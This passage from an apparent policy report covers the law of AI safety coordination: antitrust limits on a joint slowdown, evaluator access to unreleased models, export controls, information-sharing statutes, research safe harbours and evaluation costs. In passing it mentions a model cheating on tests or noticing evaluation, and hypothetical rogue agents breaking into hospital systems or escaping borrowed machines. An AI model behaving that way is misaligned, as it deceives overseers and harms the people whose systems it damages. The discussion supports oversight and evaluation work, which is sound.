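These answers deal more with sharing safety information than with a slowdown. Kanter may be right that developers can already exchange warnings, but that doesn't mean they can agree on how fast to train their models. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, but those talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

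Woodward said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement to cover AI. He added that no company had yet asked to see him, Perfil reports in *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

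The Justice Department does not appear to have issued the updated guidance by mid-November. It also has no general guidelines in force on collaboration between competitors, because it and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the 2000 version in December 2024. The two agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026.

US Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Asianet Newsable relays a report, based on an unnamed source, that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill.

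### Who is bound by a legal assurance

Developers could ask for several kinds of assurance, and the differences matter most when somebody other than the federal government sues.

| | Who gives it | Whom it binds | What the developer still risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guidance** | The Justice Department, the FTC or both | Nobody strictly, though the agencies usually follow it and courts may find it persuasive | Lawsuits by states and private plaintiffs; a change of policy |
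| **Business-review letter** | The Justice Department, about one proposal | Nobody strictly; it states the department's present intention | The same, and action over anything the developer did not disclose |
| **Safe harbour** | An agency in its guidance, or Congress in a statute | Only the agency as a matter of policy, or the courts too if it is in a statute | Action over conduct outside its limits |
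| **Statutory exemption** | Congress | Federal agencies, courts and private plaintiffs, within its terms | State law, unless Congress overrides it, and foreign law |

A business-review letter is the quickest way to get an answer about a particular plan. Phelan, Folio and Worth (2026), in *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return*, report that the Justice Department has revived the practice. But the department can change its mind. In 2015 it told the IEEE, an engineering standards body, that it did not intend to challenge a new policy on patent licences, and in 2020, under a different president, it added a much less favourable letter. President Trump had already nominated someone else to lead the antitrust division when Woodward made his offer, so developers could not be sure how long his views would count.

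None of this stops private lawsuits, which are the developers' strongest argument for legal certainty. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. A favourable letter from Woodward would not have prevented them from suing.

Suppose 20 million people pay for these services, and a court finds that an unlawful six-month slowdown made each subscription worth $2 a month less. The subscribers' loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe triple that, or $720 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one company, which would have no right under federal law to recover a share from the others. A small developer might therefore avoid even an agreement with fairly low legal risk if larger companies had joined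 it.

The subscribers may well lose. They have to show that the companies agreed to something, and a chief executive who publicly endorses slowing down has not necessarily promised to do it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the subscribers sued. They may also struggle to show what better product they would otherwise have had. Legal 500 reports that a federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would have been available.

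ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking the government for regulation or an exemption. But even a weak case costs money to defend, so a cautious legal department may stop conversations that the law allows.

Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce rejected a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room to work together than the debate over a waiver suggests. That seems right for shared warnings and common tests, but guidance can do little to protect a joint slowdown because it does not bind the people most likely to sue.

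Congress could limit the danger of an antitrust exemption by requiring the government to approve and supervise the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act this way in 2020, when it set up a voluntary agreement between companies to supply medical equipment during the pandemic. Companies that followed the approved plan had a defence against antitrust claims. The government called the meetings, and the Attorney General first had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

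## Sharing confidential data and access to models

Competition law limits what a developer may tell its rivals, but it matters much less when the developer shares confidential information with a government tester. The main obstacles in that case are trade secrets, personal data, official secrecy and export controls.

### What an evaluator may need

An evaluator needs only an ordinary account to test how well a public model writes code, but may need most of the items below to test whether an unreleased model could help someone attack a power station.

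| Item | Why an evaluator wants it | Main legal interests |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | To find dangers before the public can use it | Trade secrets; export control if the tester is foreign |
| Version without safeguards | To measure what the model could do if someone got past them | Trade secrets; export control; classification of the results |
| Reasoning traces, the model's step-by-step working | To see whether it cheated or noticed the test | Trade secrets, because a rival could train a model on them |
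| Training records | To check whether the model had already seen the questions | Trade secrets; personal data |
| Incident logs | To reconstruct what an agent did | Personal data; the victims' confidential information |
| Hazardous test sets | To test knowledge of weapons, for example | Classification; export control |

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer that shares a trade secret with a tester under a non-disclosure agreement keeps its legal protection, but may lose that protection by sharing the secret with someone who has no duty to keep it confidential.

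A developer cannot waive other people's rights by signing a contract with a tester. If an incident log includes a customer's medical question, for example, the customer still has rights over that data under European data protection law. The developer may have to remove the personal details or find another legal ground for sharing them.

A voluntary standard cannot waive official secrecy. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, including a private company, creates it. A tester who prompts a model without safeguards to explain part of a nuclear weapon's design may therefore have produced a document that most of the developer's staff are not allowed to read.

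Testers also have secrets. An institute may not want the developer to see its questions about nerve agents, partly because the developer might train its next model on them. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can normally record every question. The institute could ask the developer not to record them, or it could run the model itself, but then it would need the weights and would have to protect them from theft.

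### Access by consent

Government institutes have mostly obtained access through voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with both companies in 2025, but these are not legally binding.

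A developer that consents to testing can give testers more access than an ordinary account provides. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had shown AISI non-public details of its safeguards and switched some of them off for the tests. A tester with only a legal right to use the model might not have known what to ask for.

An access agreement would normally settle which version of the model the tester gets and for how long, who may see the results, and whether the developer may check a report before publication. During that check, the developer can catch a trade secret that the tester included by accident, but can also argue for softer wording.

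Either side can withdraw from a non-binding memorandum, but a non-disclosure agreement usually binds the tester, often for longer than the tester has access to the model. A developer could therefore stop the tests after a worrying first result and still prevent the testers from disclosing it. A better contract would let the testers finish the tests and warn named authorities about a serious danger. The developer is more likely to accept these terms before testing starts, when nobody knows the result.

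### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access and set out how the framework should work.

1. The agencies develop a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
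2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait much longer. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and the order has no criteria for choosing partners. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not meet it.

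Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. However, the order gives no one a right they can enforce against the government in court. A developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law. One possibility is the statute that makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, though a prosecution would not compensate the developer.

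The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or other advance approval for releasing a model. Agencies therefore cannot use the framework to require licences, but they keep any powers they already have under other laws.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but it did not release the document, disclose the testing metrics or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, it was still unclear by 13 October whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.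 Companies can agree to secret terms, but outsiders cannot tell what they have agreed to or whether the government is keeping its side of the agreement.

### When a government objects

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic described the department's letter as an order to suspend access by "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The company concluded it had to shut the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

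In the meantime, the department had partly lifted its licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter that removed the requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. An evaluator's access could therefore depend on whether it was on that list.

It is uncertain whether the department had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who prompts a model sees only its answer, not its weights or source code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

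The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is unpersuasive, because the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable form of a program even though an expert may be able to reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible. Sending the weights abroad is a much clearer case, because the recipient gets the technology itself.

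The episode may have changed what other developers took "voluntary" to mean. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The think tank is a critic of the administration, and Conner wrote both this article and the one on the framework's open questions. Even so, a company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's product has good reason to agree to a request.

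Government objections also disrupted AISI's access. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* adds that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to certain American organisations.

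In a letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap and added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

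Neither the request nor the reversal seems to have needed a new law. If Britain passed a statute giving AISI a right of access, the US government could still tell an American company to refuse, and the company would have to weigh one country's penalties against the other's.

### Protecting what developers share

A developer that gives information to an agency may worry about who else will obtain it. The US Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for confidential commercial information, but a journalist can challenge the agency's use of it, and the exemption does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. One agency's promise of confidentiality also may not bind another agency that wants to investigate the developer.

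The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides a more complete set of protections. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's methods or a flaw in a program, and "defensive measures", which are ways of stopping an attack. Law firms' summaries list the main protections (Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*; Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*; Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, 2025). The details in the table come from the statute.

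| The company's fear | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Someone will sue it for sharing | Courts must dismiss claims over sharing that followed the Act's rules |
| A journalist will request the information | Information shared with the government is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws |
| Sharing will waive legal privilege | Sharing with the government does not waive privilege or trade secret protection |
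| A regulator will use it against the company | Agencies may not use it to regulate or punish the company's lawful activities, though it may inform some cybersecurity rules |
| Rivals who share will break competition law | Private companies may exchange it for cybersecurity purposes |

The company must have a cybersecurity purpose for sharing, and it must first remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. To be protected from lawsuits when it sends information to the government, it generally has to use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security.

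The Act protects a company from liability for sharing information about an incident, but not for the incident itself. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and the agent's developer reports how it happened, the hospital cannot sue over the report but can still sue over the break-in. This limit is sensible because a careless company could otherwise escape responsibility for damage by reporting it.

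AI testing often produces information that the Act was not written for. The address of a server that a rogue agent used in an attack would probably qualify as an indicator, as would a flaw that a model found in widely used software. It is less clear whether reasoning traces that explain why the agent attacked would qualify. The Act does not cover evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen, unless that evidence also reveals a threat to computers. It also does not cover sharing with foreign governments, so an American developer that warned AISI directly could not rely on the Act.

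Congress let these protections lapse when the Act expired on 30 September 2025, and again for a few days after the first extension ran out on 30 January 2026. It has revived the Act through short extensions. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in early November 2026 that the latest one ran until 11 December. The House's defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

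If the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act expires, information that companies have already shared stays protected, but their lawyers have to assess new exchanges without that protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that sharing between companies might then collapse. That may be too pessimistic, since companies shared threat information before 2015 and can still use contracts. But they would probably share less, and more slowly.

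A similar law for AI could cover evaluation results, near misses and evidence of loss of control. It would need to define clearly which information qualifies, or a developer might send an agency embarrassing documents to keep them away from regulators. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting only the copy the agency receives, so that a court or regulator could still demand the original from the developer under its ordinary powers.

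### Europe's power to demand access

The European Commission can demand information and access without the developer's consent. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider must supply, and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent.

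Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either to judge compliance when the information it has received is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and carry the same maximum fine as failing to report a serious incident. If a provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, so a developer can lose the right to withdraw a voluntary promise.

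The Commission used its new powers within weeks to send information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, asking about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It did not ask for access to the models. The requests came after hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

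Staffing may limit how far the Commission can go. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. With more than 30 companies to examine, that is little more than one person per company. Outside experts can help, but the office's staff still have to decide what to ask them.

European powers are also weaker before a model is released, which is the stage that concerns AISI most. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far Article 92 would let the Commission test a model that a company had never offered in Europe. A company may therefore give AISI voluntary access to a model before the Commission has the legal power to require access.

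Compelled access may also be less informative than willing access. An engineer who wants the test to succeed can explain which settings bring out a model's best performance, while a company under orders may answer only what the Commission asked. The Commission's power is most useful for getting access when a developer refuses, or for giving developers a reason to cooperate.

### Safe harbours for outside researchers

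Independent researchers who find dangers in public models have no agreement like AISI's. A researcher who tries to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon may break the company's terms of use and lose their account. Depending on the method, the company might also sue, or a prosecutor might treat the test as hacking.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises. The first is not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. The second is not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, and an independent body could decide who qualifies for this protection. Without the second promise, a researcher protected from legal action could still lose access halfway through a study.

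Companies can make both promises without a new law, but these promises do not bind prosecutors. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The department can change this policy, and it may not cover testing whether a model gives biased or dangerous answers. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because it was not convinced that this law was what hindered the researchers.

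A statute could offer firmer protection to researchers who report their findings to the developer promptly, avoid other people's data and do not publish instructions for causing harm. These conditions matter because a criminal could also claim to be doing research. But if the conditions were too strict, a developer could accuse almost any critic of breaking one.

None of this would let outsiders see an unreleased model. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a closer precedent from social media, requiring very large platforms to give data to regulator-approved researchers studying systemic risks. A similar rule for AI could give approved researchers access that a developer might otherwise reserve for researchers friendly to it.

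### Telling Singapore

Suppose AISI is testing an unreleased American model with the developer's consent. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in a controller used in power stations and writes a program that exploits it. Singapore's power stations use the same controller, so AISI wants to warn the Singaporean government.

Before sharing results with a partner government, AISI has to check its agreement with the developer. It needs no further consent if the agreement allows sharing with that government by name, but it has to ask if the agreement limits results to the British government. English law has a public-interest defence for someone who breaks a confidence to expose a serious danger, but AISI would be reluctant to rely on it because developers might not give it access to another model.

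AISI may need permission from the United States as well. If American officials contributed classified findings, Britain has to ask them before sharing those findings. American export rules can also apply when technology is sent from Britain to a third country. The rules on hacking tools make an exception for reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, which would probably cover a warning to Singapore's cybersecurity agency. It is less clear whether the exception would cover sending a full copy of the attack program for research. The unpublished White House framework could contain other restrictions.

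British officials have to approve the message too. AISI is part of a government department, and its staff could commit an offence by disclosing some kinds of protected information without authority. If the transcripts contain personal data, AISI should remove it or make sure data protection law allows the transfer. AISI would also have to respect any limits set by whoever supplied the test questions.

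Singapore, in turn, has to promise to protect what it receives. It has no general freedom of information law, so a public request for the information is less of a worry than in Canada. AISI would still want Singapore to agree not to pass the details to another government or to a local competitor of the developer.

The number of permissions depends on what AISI sends.

| What AISI sends | Developer's permission | US permission | Other requirements |
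|---|---|---|---|
| "This controller has a flaw; here is how to protect it" | Perhaps not, if it reveals nothing about the model and the contract allows it | Probably not, unless the details are classified | British approval; coordination with the controller's maker |
| The model's name and what it did | Yes, unless agreed in advance | Perhaps, if classified or covered by the framework | British approval; Singapore's promise of confidentiality |
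| Full transcripts and the attack program | Yes, unless agreed in advance | Quite possibly, under export rules | The same, plus removal of personal data and the test owner's consent |
| Access to the model itself | Yes | Possibly, and much more likely if AISI sends the weights | A separate access agreement with Singapore |

The first message might be enough to protect the power stations. It would be less useful against a danger that nobody can patch, such as a model's skill in designing pathogens, because Singapore would need to know which model to watch for.

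Delay may do as much damage as refusal. Suppose AISI needs four permissions for the full transcripts, and each has an 80% chance of arriving within a week. If the chances are independent, there is only a 41% chance that all four arrive within the week. Settling two of them in advance would raise that to 64%.

Britain and Singapore signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI safety in 2024, but it cannot waive the developer's rights or American controls. The Paris call would not fill the gap, since none of the three governments in this example has signed it. According to Global News, the call promises early warnings about "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which may not include a successful laboratory test.

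A British statute could let AISI share serious findings with approved foreign institutes and stop contracts from forbidding this. Only the US government could remove the American restrictions. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that protect it adequately.

Financial regulators faced the same problem when they investigated fraud across borders. Since 2002, more than 120 of them have signed the information-sharing memorandum of IOSCO, their international association. The memorandum is not legally binding, but a regulator can join only after showing that its country's law lets it obtain the information and pass it on. The British and Singaporean regulators have signed.

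## Sharing computing power for evaluation

Even if AISI and Singapore had every permission they needed to test the American model together, someone would still have to provide the computers. The cost would depend on how long the testers let the model work on each task.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces such as parts of words, and developers charge customers by the token. An agent can use tens of millions of tokens on one long task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task in cyber tests. It measures the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes four times out of five. For the newest models, the higher limit raised this from about 2 hours to about 14. One simulated attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model could finish it until AISI allowed at least 30 million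 tokens.

A tester with a small budget may therefore underestimate a dangerous model. Suppose tokens cost $5 per million on average and the tester makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks. The test would cost at most $6,250 with the lower limit and $125,000 with the higher one.

### What frontier tests cost

The first three figures below come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and the last two from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

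| Test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One agent trying to replicate 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, run once | $40,000 |
| The same models and benchmarks, run eight times | $320,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra's single attempt at each of 68 unsolved mathematical problems | $20,000 |
| All of Epoch AI's attempts at those problems with Astra | Over $220,000 |

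Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the official run, which allowed $300 per problem, and five across all attempts. Epoch AI also varied the agent's set-up, so the extra money may not explain the whole improvement. But two solutions to one problem cost $405 and $1,384, more than the official limit allowed.

Evaluators can often cut the computing for benchmarks with fixed questions by a factor of 100 or more and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the largest reduction that Hugging Face reports is a factor of about 3.5. Evaluators also pay repeatedly for the same tests because most of them publish only a score, not the full logs that others could reuse if they trusted whoever ran the test.

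*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough, timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year. It argues that this is worth paying for because running a model of a given ability soon gets cheaper, so an expensive test today can show what capabilities many more people will be able to afford later.

### Depending on the developer

If a developer keeps its model's weights private, only the developer or its cloud provider can run the model, so an evaluator cannot gain the ability to run it just by buying chips. The evaluator's own machines can still host the test environment, a judge model, or models whose weights are public.

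*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that outside testers often share a single connection to an unreleased model and quickly reach its usage limit. Some had only days to test a model, down from weeks. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that developers give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

Developers often give evaluators free credits. In March 2026 an attacker stole the key to one of METR's accounts and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR missed the theft partly because its own tests use so many tokens, and partly because it was not paying for them (METR, 2026). METR takes no money from AI companies, but it states on its website that it uses "significant free tokens". It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably afford to pay for public models, but developers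 may not sell access to unreleased ones.

A developer can reduce an evaluator's credits after an unwelcome report, and the evaluator knows this while writing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that METR has softened its findings, and METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was unflattering to OpenAI.

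Disclosure lets readers allow for the conflict of interest. AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluation, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). OpenAI sponsored the original FrontierMath benchmark, but *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this publicly. Epoch AI did not have permission when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it did not know who was paying.

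Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair payment for their work. A fee that the developer pays in advance, whatever the result, puts less pressure on evaluators than credits the developer can withdraw at any time.

Governments can also depend on one another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each of the Network's three joint tests also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third test, but no document shows it running a model in any of them. The same is true of Canada, so national wealth does not fully explain the division. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

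### From a contract to a treaty

Governments and evaluators can share computing power through six kinds of legal arrangement, listed here from lightest to heaviest.

| Arrangement | Who can use it | What it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or donated credits | Anyone able to sign a contract | Renting or receiving machine time | The supplier may be the company under test |
| Memorandum between agencies | Public bodies | Planning joint tests and reserving machines | Usually not binding, and brings no new money |
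| US cooperative research and development agreement | Federal laboratories and outside partners | Exchanging staff, services and equipment | The laboratory cannot give its partner money |
| Appropriation by statute | A national legislature | Buying or building machines | Often needs renewing every year |
| EU joint undertaking | The EU, participating countries and sometimes companies | Pooling budgets and owning machines | EU rules decide who gets access |
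| Treaty organisation | States | A jointly owned facility with its own staff and budget | Slow to create |

A memorandum between agencies can save time but may not save money. Under the US Economy Act, a federal agency that orders services from another normally pays their actual cost. If CAISSI wanted time on one of the Energy Department's supercomputers, the two agencies could settle the schedule and security rules in a memorandum, but CAISSI would still need a budget to pay for it.

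The cooperative agreement gives an American laboratory more freedom. Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2011) lets laboratory directors sign one with other federal agencies, states, companies, foundations, universities and "other persons", if their agency permits it. The laboratory may accept money, staff, services and property from its partner, and may provide all of these except money in return. The work has to be research or development that fits the laboratory's mission. The laboratory can keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years. NIST used such agreements to enrol members in its AI consortium.

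A developer could therefore lend CAISSI computing power under a cooperative agreement. The agreement would make the loan lawful, but CAISSI would still depend on a company it was testing.

A government can buy its own computers if the legislature appropriates the money. Britain paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and promised AISI priority access. For 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute that became CAISI. That amount would pay for many of the tests in the cost table, but it also had to cover salaries.

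The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) pools money from the EU and participating countries to buy supercomputers. Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 gives it legal personality and lets it operate until the end of 2033. A 2024 amendment extended its work to supercomputers designed for AI. The EU's share of each machine's time matches its share of the cost. Users generally have to be in the EU or in a country associated with one of its funding programmes, so an American institute could not simply apply.

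CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was established by a convention that 12 states signed in 1953. Members contribute according to their national income. The convention would be a poor template for testing dangerous models, because it requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

### What public bodies may spend and accept

The US Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation. The Antideficiency Act also bars officials from committing more money than Congress has provided, and from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Without such limits, an agency could use private donations to expand work that Congress had refused to fund.

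American agencies can accept private resources if a statute allows it. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, may accept gifts of property, though it is less clear whether cloud credits count as property. The National Science Foundation has its own power to accept donations, and Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits to the foundation's pilot scheme for AI researchers. CAISI would have to check its legal authority and the ethics rules before taking credits from a developer.

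Liability is harder to settle. If an agent escapes from a borrowed machine and damages a hospital's computers, the machine's owner may want the borrower to cover any claim. But a US agency generally cannot promise to pay an unlimited sum, because the bill might exceed its appropriation. The parties could agree on a cap or buy insurance, or Congress could authorise a larger guarantee.

Government buyers also have to follow procurement rules. In the EU, a central government body normally has to invite competing bids for a services contract worth more than about €140,000, and a single large series of tests can cost more than that.

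EU state-aid rules may apply if a government gives a commercial evaluator free computing time, because this could give the evaluator an unfair advantage over competitors. Aid of up to €300,000 over three years is generally exempt. The rules are unlikely to apply to a public institute that uses the computing time for its own official tests, since it is not selling anything.

### When export controls block willing partners

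American rules require a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. The rules still apply after the chips leave America, so a British institute could not avoid them by sending its own machines on to Beijing.

Members of the Network could face restrictions too. A rule issued in January 2025 would have limited chip exports to most of the world, including Kenya and Singapore. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but another administration could try something similar.

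A partner that cannot import chips may still be able to use them remotely through a cloud service. There are exceptions, for example if the provider knows that a Chinese customer will use the chips to train a model for military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls.

An American institute and a Chinese one might agree to test a model in a data centre in Singapore. Even if the chips were there lawfully and the Chinese testers were allowed to log in, the US government could still restrict access to the model, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

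### Who would pay

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he expects most of its funding to come from industry, partly to provide computing power for large-scale tests. Fortune (2026) notes that this would spare taxpayers but invite complaints about conflicts of interest.

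Industry money can be steadier than public money. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that fees from member companies could pay for testing without waiting for annual appropriations. But companies have more influence over the testing body if they can stop paying. If five developers funded the body with $20 million each and one left after a bad result, the body would lose a fifth of its budget. A compulsory fee would remove that threat, but it would need a statute.

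Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), propose funding different parts of evaluation from different sources. Only neutral, non-industry funds would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Any agreement with a developer would cover both several years of funding and access to its models, so that the company could not quietly withdraw one or the other.

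This seems better than letting developers pay for everything, but the line between specifications and tools is less clear than it looks. The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, so a company that paid for the shared harness would have a strong interest in its design. Nguyen and colleagues also do not say where the neutral money would come from. Governments and philanthropies are the obvious candidates, but they have their own priorities.

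An intermediary might reduce the conflict further. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also chose who tested each model, a developer could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

### Whether sharing needs a treaty

Countries can run most joint evaluations without a treaty, although people who call for a "CERN for AI" sometimes assume that sharing computing power requires one. One institute can rent machines and let another log in, or each can run part of the test on its own.

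CERN itself shares computing under a looser arrangement. About 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries process data from its largest particle accelerator under a memorandum that is expressly not legally binding, and each country's funders pay for their own centres. AI institutes could pledge computing time in the same way. The physicists have an advantage, though, because everyone involved wants the results and a treaty organisation already runs the accelerator.

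A treaty protects funding better than a memorandum when a new government wants to save money, because leaving a treaty is more formal and more embarrassing. But it cannot guarantee permanent funding. Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined only in 1983. EU countries could create EuroHPC without a new treaty only because the existing EU treaties let the Council set up joint undertakings. Britain, Japan and Kenya have no equivalent power to create one together.

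Countries that want to own a facility jointly need a legal entity to hold it, which can be an ordinary company. The countries behind the Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope, began designing it through a British non-profit company in 2011. Before construction they moved to a treaty organisation, which gave the project a firmer basis for long-term funding. Countries signed the treaty in March 2019, and it took effect in January 2021. AI chips go out of date much faster than telescopes, so institutes that wanted a joint facility would probably have to rent machines under contract while their governments negotiated a treaty.

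## An industry self-regulator and the power it can be given

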